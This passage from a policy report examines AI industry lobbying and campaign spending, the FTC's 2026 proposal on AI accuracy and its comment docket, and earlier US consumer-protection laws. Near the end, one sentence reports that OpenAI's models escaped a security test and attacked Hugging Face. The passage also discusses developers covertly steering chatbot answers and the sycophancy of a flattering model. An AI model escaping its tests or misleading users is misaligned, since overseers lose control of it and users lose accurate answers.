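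Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of The New York Times's AI coverage in which 67 percent of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6 percent from civil society. Officials who follow AI through the news therefore hear much more from companies, even if nobody lobbies them.

### Lobbying and campaign money

US organizations that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61 percent more on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the government watchdog POGO. Meta spent more than any other large technology company, according to Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene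 pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting.

Campaign money is harder to trace. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, and dark money groups spend on elections without naming their donors. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants stricter campaign finance rules, adds up what AI companies and leading figures in the industry gave to both. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) analyzes federal election records for the two largest networks of AI super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes its findings, including that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure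 rules.

| What the figure covers | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | July to September 2026 | About $7.5 million | POGO |
| Lobbying by Meta | July to September 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Lobbying by Google | January to June 2026 | About $6.5 million | Digi.no |
| Lobbying by Microsoft | January to June 2026 | About $5 million | Digi.no |
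| Donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups | Before the 2026 midterms | Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |
| Spending by Leading the Future and Public First | 2026 primaries | $50.7 million | Bot Mutiny |

The lobbying totals cover everything a company lobbies on. Meta's total includes subjects such as social media and taxes, and nobody outside the company can say how much went to AI. Consumer groups also lobby, but on a smaller scale. Industry had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to Public Citizen figures cited by Wei and colleagues. Olson's theory predicts that imbalance, but it has more trouble explaining why companies spend so little. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, so $7.5 million in a quarter is trivial for companies that stand to lose billions under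 an unfavorable law. Perhaps a little lobbying has a large effect, or companies doubt that more would help.

Some of the campaign money comes from supporters of AI regulation. Public First backs candidates who favor safeguards on AI, and Anthropic gave $20 million to an affiliated group in February 2026. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for secure AI, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Campaign Legal Center's total includes both Anthropic's donations and those of OpenAI's leaders and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who largely oppose regulation.

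Voters who want AI regulation therefore had a wealthy ally, as might happen if rivalry between firms benefits the public, but they had no say in what that ally asked for. When Anthropic announced the gift, it named aims such as transparency about the safety of advanced models, export controls on chips, and rules on biological and cyber risks, but none of the aims it listed concerned ordinary wrong answers.

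### The vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Large technology companies and investors wanted the ban, arguing that 50 different sets of rules would hold back American developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it. Senators rewrote the provision so that states that regulated AI risked losing federal broadband money, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter ban with exceptions for child safety and artists' likenesses. She then abandoned the deal and led an effort to remove the ban, which the Senate did on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1.

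The vote overstates how one-sided the contest was, since many senators probably abandoned the ban only once it was clear that it would fail. But the companies still lost to opponents with far less money, including child safety groups, musicians, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. The state officials had a concentrated interest, because the ban would have taken away some of their power. They also already had staff, lawyers and access to senators, so nobody had to organize them.

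Opponents of the ban also had an easier task than supporters of an accuracy rule would. They only needed to preserve existing law by keeping a provision out of one bill, whereas supporters of a new rule have to win at every stage. Industry still got some of what it wanted in December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order that, among other things, instructed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

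### The 2026 elections

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had written a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, ran for Congress in 2026. In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, Leading the Future spent money to oppose Bores and Public First spent money to support Bores. Their combined $21.3 million was more than two-fifths of everything the two networks spent in primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June, as opponents of AI regulation had wanted, but there were several strong candidates and it is unclear how much the spending affected the result. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue, which may be true.

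The general election went worse for the industry. Its super PACs lost their biggest bet, a race in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts," but it had an incentive to describe them that way, and Republicans in close races may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

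The super PACs' overall record makes them look more successful than they were. Sledge's analysis found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million on the midterms, and White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, points out that they won the races they were always going to win, while most of their money in competitive races backed losers. Money given to a safe candidate can still be useful to a company, because the winner will remember who helped. If that is the purpose, the effects would appear in what members of Congress do over the next two years, not in election results.

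### Whether advocacy groups distort policy too

In an essay on AI safety and capture, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that advocates for regulation can do as much harm as industry lobbyists. The essay applies the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists," named for bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. In R Street's version, the Baptists are sincere safety advocates, who make regulation politically respectable. The bootleggers are large AI companies, which can afford compliance costs that would severely hurt smaller rivals. As a result, R Street argues, consumers face higher prices and fewer choices.

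The theory is plausible, partly because Anthropic, a leading developer, pays for campaigns in favor of regulation. A former congressional staffer also told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. R Street points out that entrepreneurs who have not yet started a company are missing from these debates. They are as unorganized as any group of consumers, and a costly accuracy test could keep them from ever starting.

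There is little evidence that this is the main problem, however. R Street gives no example of an AI rule that came about this way. Companies using AI policy against competitors came up in only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews, and one of the experts thought it made little sense to worry about regulatory barriers when training a leading model already costs billions of dollars. The large companies put most of their effort in 2025 into stopping state rules. They would have had less reason to do so if they had expected those rules to protect them from competition.

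R Street makes a stronger argument about attention, suggesting that advocacy groups shape how lawmakers understand a new subject by giving some problems legitimacy and pushing others aside. This can happen even when every advocate is honest and no company benefits. Groups worried about extinction, job losses or children's safety compete for the same few hours of a legislator's time, and the best-organized groups' concerns come first. R Street proposes leaving much of AI governance to private bodies, but they would also have to decide whose concerns to hear.

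### How much of this concerns accuracy

Wei and colleagues asked their experts what AI regulation should achieve and recorded 14 goals, including preventing harm, transparency, privacy and innovation. None is specifically about whether AI systems give people accurate information, though some could cover accuracy, since a wrong answer about a drug can cause harm.

Accuracy also gets little attention elsewhere in the debate. POGO listed the concerns behind criticism of the industry as unemployment, the water and electricity that data centers use, learning loss, isolation and threats to human existence. Campaign Legal Center's list includes jobs, privacy and election disinformation, which usually means people using AI to deceive others, not a chatbot mistakenly giving a voter last year's deadline. Child safety, artists' rights and the states' own powers were among the most prominent issues in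 the fight over state laws. The bill that Bores wrote was about severe harms from the most advanced models. According to Digi.no, the companies' lobbyists have been busy with data centers and government control of those models.

Copyright is better represented than accuracy because it affects people's incomes. Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical letters, one from an artist in the animation industry and one from a small business owner with clients in the entertainment industry. Both object that AI companies took their work without consent and now compete with them for clients. Each writer has a livelihood at stake and knows who is threatening it. This combination, which users who get wrong answers usually lack, led to an organized letter-writing campaign.

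One exception is the voluntary guide to managing AI risks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, which lists being "valid and reliable" among the traits of trustworthy AI. Many companies commented on the guide while the agency was writing it, and one of Wei and colleagues' experts cited this as a possible case of industry flooding officials with information. The Federal Trade Commission's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy is a more direct exception.

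Nobody can calculate the share of lobbying that concerns accuracy, because the companies' quarterly reports list the issues they lobbied on but don't break down spending by issue. A researcher could search the reports for words like "accuracy" and "hallucination" and compare the results with those for "copyright" or "data centers." But a low count could mean either that companies would accept an accuracy rule or that they haven't yet had a reason to fight one. Federal lawmakers have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI in the current Congress, according to figures that POGO cites, and companies have no need to lobby against an accuracy rule that none of those bills contains.

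## Case study: the US regulator's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, released a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems and gave the public until July 31 to comment. The FTC excluded ordinary mistakes from the policy, and several consumer organizations asked the agency to withdraw it, although nearly every AI user would seem to gain from a policy on AI accuracy.

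### From "woke AI" to state laws

The proposal grew out of two executive orders, not complaints about wrong answers. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," which barred federal agencies from buying AI models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas." ("Woke" is the administration's word for progressive views on race, gender and similar subjects.) The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) that the order treated accuracy and ideology as opposites, as the FTC did a year later.

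The second, an order signed on December 11, 2025, told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the FTC to explain how federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models." The order named Colorado's AI law as an example.

Colorado's legislature had passed that law in 2024. It required AI companies to avoid outputs that could have a disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group than another, even unintentionally. Elon Musk's xAI sued over it in April 2026, the Justice Department joined the suit, and a federal court blocked enforcement, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). In May the legislature replaced the law with one that takes effect in January 2027 and gives consumers rights when automated systems make decisions about them. The FTC objected to the new law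 too, writing in a footnote that it "poses many of the same concerns."

The FTC (2026) announced that it had voted 2-0 for the proposal. Congress designed the agency to have five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party, but Trump had removed both Democrats in 2025. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in the announcement that comments would help the agency write a policy that advances Trump's goal of American dominance in AI.

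A policy statement tells companies how an agency intends to apply an existing law, and creates no new duties by itself. Agencies can issue one without notice and comment, so the FTC did not have to answer objections, as it would have with a binding rule. The law firm BCLP, in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), called asking for comments on a policy statement a "curious step." But a nonbinding statement can still have effects. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, warned in March that the White House expected states to accept the coming statement and stop enforcing or passing AI laws. It also quoted Ferguson's own earlier complaint about agencies that announce "de facto rules" through supposedly nonbinding statements.

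### The legal theory

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company's claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. The agency applied this test to AI in five steps:

1. AI companies tell the public, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. The FTC cited Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion."
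2. Consumers reasonably believe this and rely on the answers, mostly without checking them.
3. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal, at the expense of what users asked for, is therefore likely to mislead them.
4. The company's motive is no defense, even if it was trying to comply with a state law.
5. A state law that requires a company to deceive its customers conflicts with the FTC Act, so federal law overrides it. Lawyers call this implied preemption, because Congress never wrote that the FTC Act displaces state law.

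Suppose a recruiter uses an AI tool to rank 100 applicants by how well they are likely to do the job. The developer worries about lawsuits in Colorado and adjusts the tool so that men and women appear equally often near the top. If the developer advertises the tool as finding the strongest candidates and keeps the adjustment secret, it has deceived the recruiter under the FTC's theory. The FTC's own example was a company that secretly trains a model to correct what its developers consider "historical injustices" in the facts.

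A company can avoid liability by telling users about its other goals. The FTC suggested that a notice buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and that disclosures should be more prominent the further a system departs from what people expect.

According to the law firm ZwillGen, the FTC also exempted cybersecurity measures and steps to curb speech that the First Amendment does not protect. Most importantly for ordinary users, it exempted hallucinations that result from the limits of a company's technology and resources, though a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how often they happen. A chatbot that gives a voter the outdated 2024 registration deadline would therefore not be the FTC's concern unless the developer had, for example, advertised a false error rate.

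### How strong the Commission's case is

The FTC was right that users need some protection from hidden steering. A person who can't tell whether an answer is correct has even less chance of discovering that a developer deliberately made it worse. The proposed remedy was also mild, because a company could pursue any goal as long as it told people.

The exemption for hallucinations also follows from the theory. A company that tries to give accurate answers and fails has not lied about its aim. In the terms Evans and colleagues use for AI systems, the FTC was demanding honesty from developers, not truthfulness from their products.

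The same reasoning could apply to sycophancy. If a developer advertised its chatbot as accurate but knowingly trained it to please people even when that made its answers less correct, it would be putting an undisclosed commercial goal ahead of its users' interests. A policy on sycophancy might help ordinary users more than one on ideology, which was the focus of the FTC's announcement. But it would be difficult to prove that a developer did this knowingly, because a company can produce a flattering model by accident, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update.

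The first step of the theory is its weakest. The FTC earlier acted against DoNotPay for claiming that its chatbot could replace a human lawyer, a specific claim the agency could test. The phrase "safe, accurate, and secure" is much vaguer. Bilal Sayyed, whose comments TechFreedom published, argued that inferring a promise to aim for the best output goes beyond the FTC's longstanding policy on deception (Sayyed (2026)). The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major AI providers have told the public and concluded that the FTC might lack a viable basis for suing them. The best answer also depends on the product, since a creative-writing tool and a health app have different aims. The FTC accepted that users expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with brevity, clarity and relevance.

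Commenters also disputed the second step. The FTC relied on a Forbes column reporting that 91 percent of users of Anthropic's AI did not fact-check its output. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which advocates for low-income consumers, replied that the underlying study could detect only 11 of the 24 habits that Anthropic associates with safe use. The study would not have counted running code or showing a draft to a colleague as checking. The center also cited a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 76 percent of Americans thought they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever.

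The FTC's source was poor, but its conclusion may still be roughly right. Cheng and colleagues found that people can distrust AI in general and still be swayed by a particular answer. The center's argument could also hurt consumers in other cases, because a company accused of exaggerating its product's accuracy could reply that everyone knows AI is unreliable, so nobody believed the claim. OpenAI's warnings about errors similarly helped it when Mark Walters sued for defamation.

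Sayyed's strongest point, about the final step, is that if a company can prevent deception by disclosing its goals, it can usually obey both Colorado and the FTC by adjusting its system and telling users. The state law then doesn't force anyone to deceive, so it doesn't directly conflict with federal law. Arnold & Porter's lawyers suggest a possible reply, that state laws might still be an obstacle to the FTC Act's purpose if they push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. No court had ruled on the theory when the FTC published it.

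### Who filed comments

The Federal Register's entry for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) showed 40 comments on July 26, five days before the deadline. The final number must be higher, because many organizations filed on the last day. Even so, the docket probably did not attract mass participation. The 40 AI dockets that Tran and colleagues studied averaged about 340 comments, although a few popular ones may account for much of the total.

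Many kinds of organizations did take part. Consumer advocates included the National Consumer Law Center, the Consumer Federation of America and Public Knowledge, which filed jointly with two digital rights groups, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The ACLU, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the privacy group EPIC (2026) also sent comments, as did free-market organizations such as the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute. The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia, all of them Democrats or serving under Democratic governors, filed together.

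Support for the proposal was harder to find, and the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group for small software developers, came closest to offering it. It agreed that secretly making answers less accurate for "undisclosed commercial or ideological ends" could break the law, and that conflicting state laws burden small companies. But it took no position on whether federal law already overrides those laws. It also asked the FTC to require evidence of a misleading claim in each case, to publish practical examples, and not to hold app developers responsible for hidden features of models they had merely built on.

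### Why consumer groups opposed it

Preemption was the most important reason. State laws give attorneys general much of their power to sue on behalf of misled users. In their joint comment, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) and its partners agreed with the FTC that people value accurate answers and rely on what AI companies tell them, but objected that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law displaces state law. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) listed state and local bans on housing discrimination among the laws that could be displaced, and wrote that the FTC clearly intended its reasoning to reach beyond Colorado.

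The FTC could have avoided this dispute by disclaiming preemption. It did so in a separate 2026 policy statement on disparate impact, writing that the document "does not preempt federal, state, or local laws."

Consumer groups also distrusted the agency's motives. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) accused it of following "a political agenda rather than its statutory mission" and called for restoring a bipartisan commission. The federation still supported vigorous use of Section 5, as it long had, but it criticized the FTC for canceling a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. The cancellation came 11 days after Trump signed the second executive order. The Lawyers' Committee (2026) thought it naive to assume that developers mainly want to give people the most accurate output. That criticism also applies to the exemption for hallucinations,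 which presumes that a company has made a sincere effort.

The third reason was a disagreement about what makes AI accurate. The National Consumer Law Center argued that removing bias makes systems more accurate, because unrepresentative data leads to mistakes about the people it leaves out. The attorneys general went further and wrote that none of the changes companies make to prevent harm or obey discrimination law reduces accuracy.

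Both sides can be right, depending on the case. Suppose that 80 percent of borrowers in each of two groups repay their loans, but a lender's AI, trained mostly on the first group, predicts 70 percent for the second. Correcting the bias makes the prediction more accurate. Now suppose instead that 80 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second actually repay, perhaps because the second group has lower incomes, and the AI predicts those rates. A developer who made the predictions equal for fear of a lawsuit would make them less accurate. There may be good reasons to treat the groups alike anyway, but the lender would want to know about the change.

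The attorneys general therefore overstated their case, and the FTC was addressing a real problem. But the FTC gave no evidence of how often the second situation arises. The National Consumer Law Center pointed out that the agency had not identified any state law that requires companies to deceive their customers.

### The government as judge of truth

Opponents from the left and the right agreed that the FTC should not decide what is true. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) opposed the proposal in a joint comment, partly on free speech grounds. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth." The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used the same phrase and warned that such a role could spread from AI to the rest of the information people see.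 The ACLU (2026) argued that developing an AI model can involve editorial decisions about what it should say, citing OpenAI's published instructions for ChatGPT to avoid gore and base factual answers on reliable evidence.

The FTC could answer that it only wanted to compare a company's conduct with its advertising. If internal emails showed that managers had ordered a chatbot to slant its answers about vaccines while the company advertised it as objective, the agency could prove deception without deciding any question about vaccines. The First Amendment generally does not protect misleading commercial claims.

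But few cases would be that clear. Without such emails, the FTC would have to infer the steering from the chatbot's answers, so it would need its own view of what an unsteered answer looks like. IAPP's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, raises the question of where that standard would come from. An accurate model might be one that faithfully reflects its training data, even if the data are skewed, or one whose training data reflect the world. These two kinds of model could give different answers to the questions about race and history that prompted the first executive order.

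An investigation can also change a company's behavior even if it never leads to a lawsuit. Arnold & Porter's lawyers warned that any perceived bias could lead to an FTC inquiry. A developer might then adjust its answers to suit whichever party ran the agency, which would be another form of undisclosed steering. This danger is greatest on contested subjects. An agency could check chatbots' answers about a state's registration deadline without settling any political argument, because the deadline has an official answer.

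### Who spoke for fewer mistakes

The FTC's exemption for hallucinations covered most of the errors that the audits of news and voting answers had found. Commenters who addressed ordinary errors responded to it in very different ways:

| Filer | What it asked the FTC to do with the proposal | What it wrote about ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Attorney General's Office and 20 others | Reject it and propose a revised policy | Objected in a footnote to the broad exemption for hallucinations |
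| National Consumer Law Center | Withdraw it and strengthen consumer protections | Cited hallucinations as evidence that people don't trust AI |
| Consumer Federation of America | Withdraw it | Asked for action on false claims about AI products and on AI posing as therapists or lawyers |
| Sayyed | Narrow or rethink its theory of deception | Wanted the exemption kept and expanded |
| Association for Competitive Technology | Revise it | Wanted the exemption kept |

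The most direct argument for reducing errors came in a footnote from the attorneys general, who wrote that hallucinations may eventually become preventable and that leaving them in would then be a developer's choice. One signer was New York's Letitia James, whose office had warned voters about chatbots giving wrong deadlines.

Their point could have been stronger, because some errors already depend on developers' choices, such as which tests they train models to do well on and how much they spend on each answer. The FTC's phrase "technological and resource constraints" lets the company decide how much to spend, so a rich developer that gives free users a cheaper, less accurate model could plausibly attribute the extra mistakes to a resource constraint. The FTC's exemption therefore covers many of the statements that Evans and colleagues would call negligent falsehoods.

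The National Consumer Law Center cited a public database listing 1,797 legal decisions in cases where AI had produced invented material to dispute the FTC's claim that people trust AI, though the same figure would support a demand for more accurate systems. The International Center for Law & Economics argued against regulation on the grounds that market forces discipline companies whose systems repeatedly give false answers. Evidence from experiments and audits suggests that market discipline works better for banks and hospitals than for people using a free chatbot.

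Consumer groups had good reason to focus on issues other than accuracy. Ordinary users would have gained little from the proposal because it exempted most of the mistakes they encounter, and they could have lost state protections. The FTC had also asked for comments about the "subversion of AI systems for ideological ends," not about wrong answers. A group with a few lawyers and a month to respond would naturally write mainly about the threat to state law.

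### After the deadline

The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026, and its attention had moved to another problem. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of September, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Ferguson said that existing consumer protection and product liability law should come first, and that new laws might be worth considering if it proved insufficient. The proposal takes a similar approach, but the investigation reportedly concerns the control of AI agents and the handling of consumers' data, not the accuracy of answers.

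The docket is weak evidence about whether the public lacks representation on accuracy. Public interest groups did file, and they had the lawyers to argue with the agency in detail. They already existed for other purposes, as Olson's critics would expect, and mostly wrote about the causes they were founded to defend. Only a footnote directly objected to the exemption for ordinary errors, as the theory of diffuse interests would predict. But the proposal also threatened state law and civil rights, and consumer groups might have focused on those threats even if they cared a great deal about wrong answers.

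Consumer groups' opposition to the proposal does not show that they are against regulating accuracy, nor does small developers' cautious support show that industry is for it. A better test would be a proposal that required developers to publish their error rates on questions with verifiable answers and left state law unchanged. Companies would then have a reason to object and consumer groups would have something to gain, so the comments would show much more about who is willing to argue for accuracy.

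## Historical cases: how consumers won protection

Nobody who commented on the FTC's proposal wrote mainly on behalf of people who get wrong answers from AI. But American consumers have won strict laws against powerful industries before, usually without being well organized. Most of the eight cases in the table fit what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics.

| Law and main result | Trigger | Leading advocate | Officials and firms that joined | Main opponents | Time taken |
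|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Food and Drug Act, 1906: banned adulterated and mislabeled food and drugs | Exposés of patent medicines and meatpacking | Harvey Wiley, chief chemist of the Agriculture Department | President Theodore Roosevelt, state chemists, Heinz, distillers of straight whiskey | Patent medicine makers, distillers of blended whiskey | 27 years from an early bill |
| State truth-in-advertising laws, from 1911: made false advertising a crime | Advertisers' worry that the public no longer believed them | *Printers' Ink*, a trade magazine | Publishers, advertising agents, retailers, manufacturers | Sellers who relied on false claims | About 10 years to reach most states |
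| Wheeler-Lea Act, 1938: let the FTC protect deceived consumers as well as competitors | A 1931 Supreme Court ruling against the FTC | The FTC | Senator Burton Wheeler, Representative Clarence Lea, advertisers who preferred the FTC to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Consumer groups that wanted stricter enforcement | 7 years from the ruling |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938: made companies show that new drugs were safe | More than 100 deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide | Senator Royal Copeland | FDA officials, women's organizations | Drug makers, publishers that sold them advertising | 5 years from the first bill |
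| Drug amendments, 1962: made companies prove that drugs worked | Birth defects from thalidomide | Senator Estes Kefauver | FDA officials, President Kennedy | Drug makers, the American Medical Association | 3 years from the first hearings |
| National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, 1966: set federal safety standards for cars | General Motors' investigation of a critic | Ralph Nader | Senators Abraham Ribicoff and Warren Magnuson, President Johnson | Carmakers | 10 years from the first hearings, 1 from Nader's book |
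| Truth in Lending Act, 1968: made lenders state the cost of credit in a standard way | No single event | Senator Paul Douglas | Senator William Proxmire, Representative Leonor Sullivan, credit unions | Banks, finance companies, retailers | 8 years from the first bill |
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010: created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | The 2008 financial crisis | Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor | Treasury officials, a coalition of over 250 groups | Banks and their trade associations | 3 years from Warren's proposal |

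### Disasters and bills that were already waiting

Wiley spent years gathering evidence for a national food law. From 1902 he tested the effects of borax and other preservatives by feeding them to young volunteers, whom newspapers called the Poison Squad. Women's clubs campaigned with him, and some firms helped for their own reasons. Heinz had learned to make ketchup without preservatives, and distillers of straight whiskey wanted cheaper blends to carry honest labels. Still, the bill passed only after magazines exposed patent medicines in 1905 and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy meatpacking plants in 1906.

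The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned false labels, but in 1911 the Supreme Court held that the ban covered only statements about what was in the bottle. The justices doubted that Congress had meant to settle disputes over medical opinion, so sellers could go on calling a worthless mixture a cancer treatment. Congress banned false claims of a cure in 1912, but only where the government could prove intent to defraud. Sellers who sincerely believed in a useless remedy could still claim that it worked.

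Copeland had been trying to replace the 1906 law for four years when, in the fall of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid version of a new antibacterial drug. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and had not tested the mixture for safety, since no law required it to. Officials could seize the product only because its name, Elixir Sulfanilamide, falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress passed the new law the following June.

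Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings in 1959 because he thought drugs cost too much. In July 1962 The Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the US market while it was causing severe birth defects in Europe. Congress passed Kefauver's bill within three months, after dropping his main proposals on prices and patents. Its best-known provision made companies prove that their drugs worked, even though thalidomide's problem was safety, because lawmakers who needed to respond to the disaster passed a version of the bill they already had.

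By the mid-1960s, close to 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, but the deaths alone did not lead to a car safety law because people mostly blamed drivers. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) that carmakers' designs were killing people who could have survived. In March 1966 the president of General Motors had to apologize at a Senate hearing because the company had hired private detectives to look into Nader's life. Congress passed the safety law that September without a vote against it. Nader had persuaded people to blame carmakers instead, and GM's behavior helped him.

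### Advertisers who wanted honest advertising

The campaign for truth in advertising is a closer parallel to AI accuracy because it concerned information and was led by businesses. Newspapers and magazines in 1900 were full of false claims, which also hurt honest advertisers because people fooled by a false advertisement "become less susceptible to legitimate ones" (TIME, *Better Business*). Hansen and Law (2006), in *The Political Economy of "Truth-in-Advertising" Regulation During the Progressive Era*, call this the rotten-apple theory, because each false advertisement reduced the value of all the others.

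Advertisers therefore had a free-rider problem of their own. Each gained from the public's trust but could also profit from abusing it, and trade groups rarely punished members who did. *Good Housekeeping* estimated that it lost more than $1 million between 1912 and 1930 by turning away suspect advertisements. Most publishers would not give up such revenue, since advertising supplied 65 percent of newspaper and magazine income by 1920.

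In 1911 *Printers' Ink* hired a New York lawyer, H. D. Nims, to write a model state law that made it a misdemeanor to publish an advertisement containing any statement of fact that was "untrue, deceptive or misleading." Unlike the federal rule on medical claims, the model law did not require proof of intent, though some states added that requirement. Most states had adopted a version by the early 1920s. Many of these laws exempted publishers, who had led the campaign, from liability for the false advertisements they printed.

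Hansen and Law tested whether the laws were a disguised favor to industry. Businesses might have wanted to make advertising harder to reduce competition among themselves, or small local firms might have wanted to hold back national brands. Hansen and Law compared newspaper and magazine advertising revenue across states in 1909, 1919 and 1929, allowing for income, urbanization and literacy. The laws did not reduce advertising, and in some estimates states with the laws had more of it. Magazines, which carried more of the national brands' advertising, did not lose advertising revenue relative to newspapers.

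These results are evidence against Stigler's view that industries seek regulation to limit competition. They are weaker evidence that advertising became more truthful, which nobody could measure directly. Revenue would also have risen if the laws had made readers more trusting without making advertisements more accurate. The conference paper *Laboring for “Truth”* points out that exaggerated claims remained common through the 1920s.

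Enforcement fell mainly to local groups of businesspeople that became known as Better Business Bureaus. They sent shoppers to check whether stores kept their advertised promises, and pressed offenders to change. In the year to May 1921 the bureaus handled 6,815 cases, of which 51 ended in prosecution. Hansen and Law think the threat of prosecution was usually enough. By the end of the 1920s the bureaus had more employees than the FTC (Balleisen 2017, *American Better Business Bureaus, the Truth-in-Advertising Movement*).

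Balleisen also describes conflicts between the bureaus' interests and those of their funders. Between 1966 and 1968, bureaus around the country gathered evidence that many Sears stores were luring customers with cheap goods and then pushing expensive ones. The Chicago bureau nevertheless avoided challenging Sears in public. The FTC did not act until 1976. From the 1980s the bureaus let companies advertise their membership, and they later began grading businesses from A to F. Critics accused them of giving paying members good grades regardless of how they treated customers. An auditor of AI accuracy that depended on developers for money would be open to the same pressure, even if its founders were sincere.

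### The FTC's power over deception

The FTC's authority to act against misleading claims about AI comes from a law Congress passed in 1938. Congress had created the agency in 1914 with power over unfair methods of competition. The FTC used this power against false advertising by arguing that dishonest firms took business from honest ones. For example, it stopped the Winsted Hosiery Company from selling mostly cotton garments under names such as "Australian Wool."

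In 1931, the Supreme Court ruled against the FTC in a case about Raladam, which sold a remedy for obesity. The FTC had shown that the company's advertising was misleading but not that it hurt any competitor. Under this ruling, the agency could do nothing if every seller of such remedies lied, because harm to customers was not enough. The Wheeler-Lea Act later banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" whether or not they hurt a competitor.

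The details of the law favored businesses. Consumer groups wanted the FDA to police food and drug advertising because it could seize products and bring criminal cases. Advertisers and publishers preferred the FTC, which mostly ordered companies to stop, and Congress gave it the job. Stole's *Advertising on Trial* reconstructs this fight from the records of consumer groups and advertising associations. Congress also protected publishers and advertising agencies from penalties as long as they identified the advertiser. The FTC's orders could take many years to have any effect. The agency began its case against Carter's Little Liver Pills in 1943, and the company didn't drop "Liver" from the name until 1959.

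Consumers gained a legal right to truthful advertising without a mass movement, mainly because an agency wanted to regain its power. They had much less say over who would enforce that right. A future law on AI accuracy could go the same way. Legislators might accept the principle easily while developers concentrate on which office applies it and with what penalties.

### Truth in Lending

In the 1960s, lenders could describe the same loan in several ways. For example, a store could lend $1,000 at "6 percent," add $60 in interest at the start and collect the $1,060 in 12 equal monthly payments. Because the borrower repaid the loan over the year, they owed only about half of the $1,000 on average, and the true annual rate was almost 11 percent. Most borrowers could not work this out, so they could not tell which lender was cheaper. A lender that quoted the true rate would have looked more expensive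 than its rivals.

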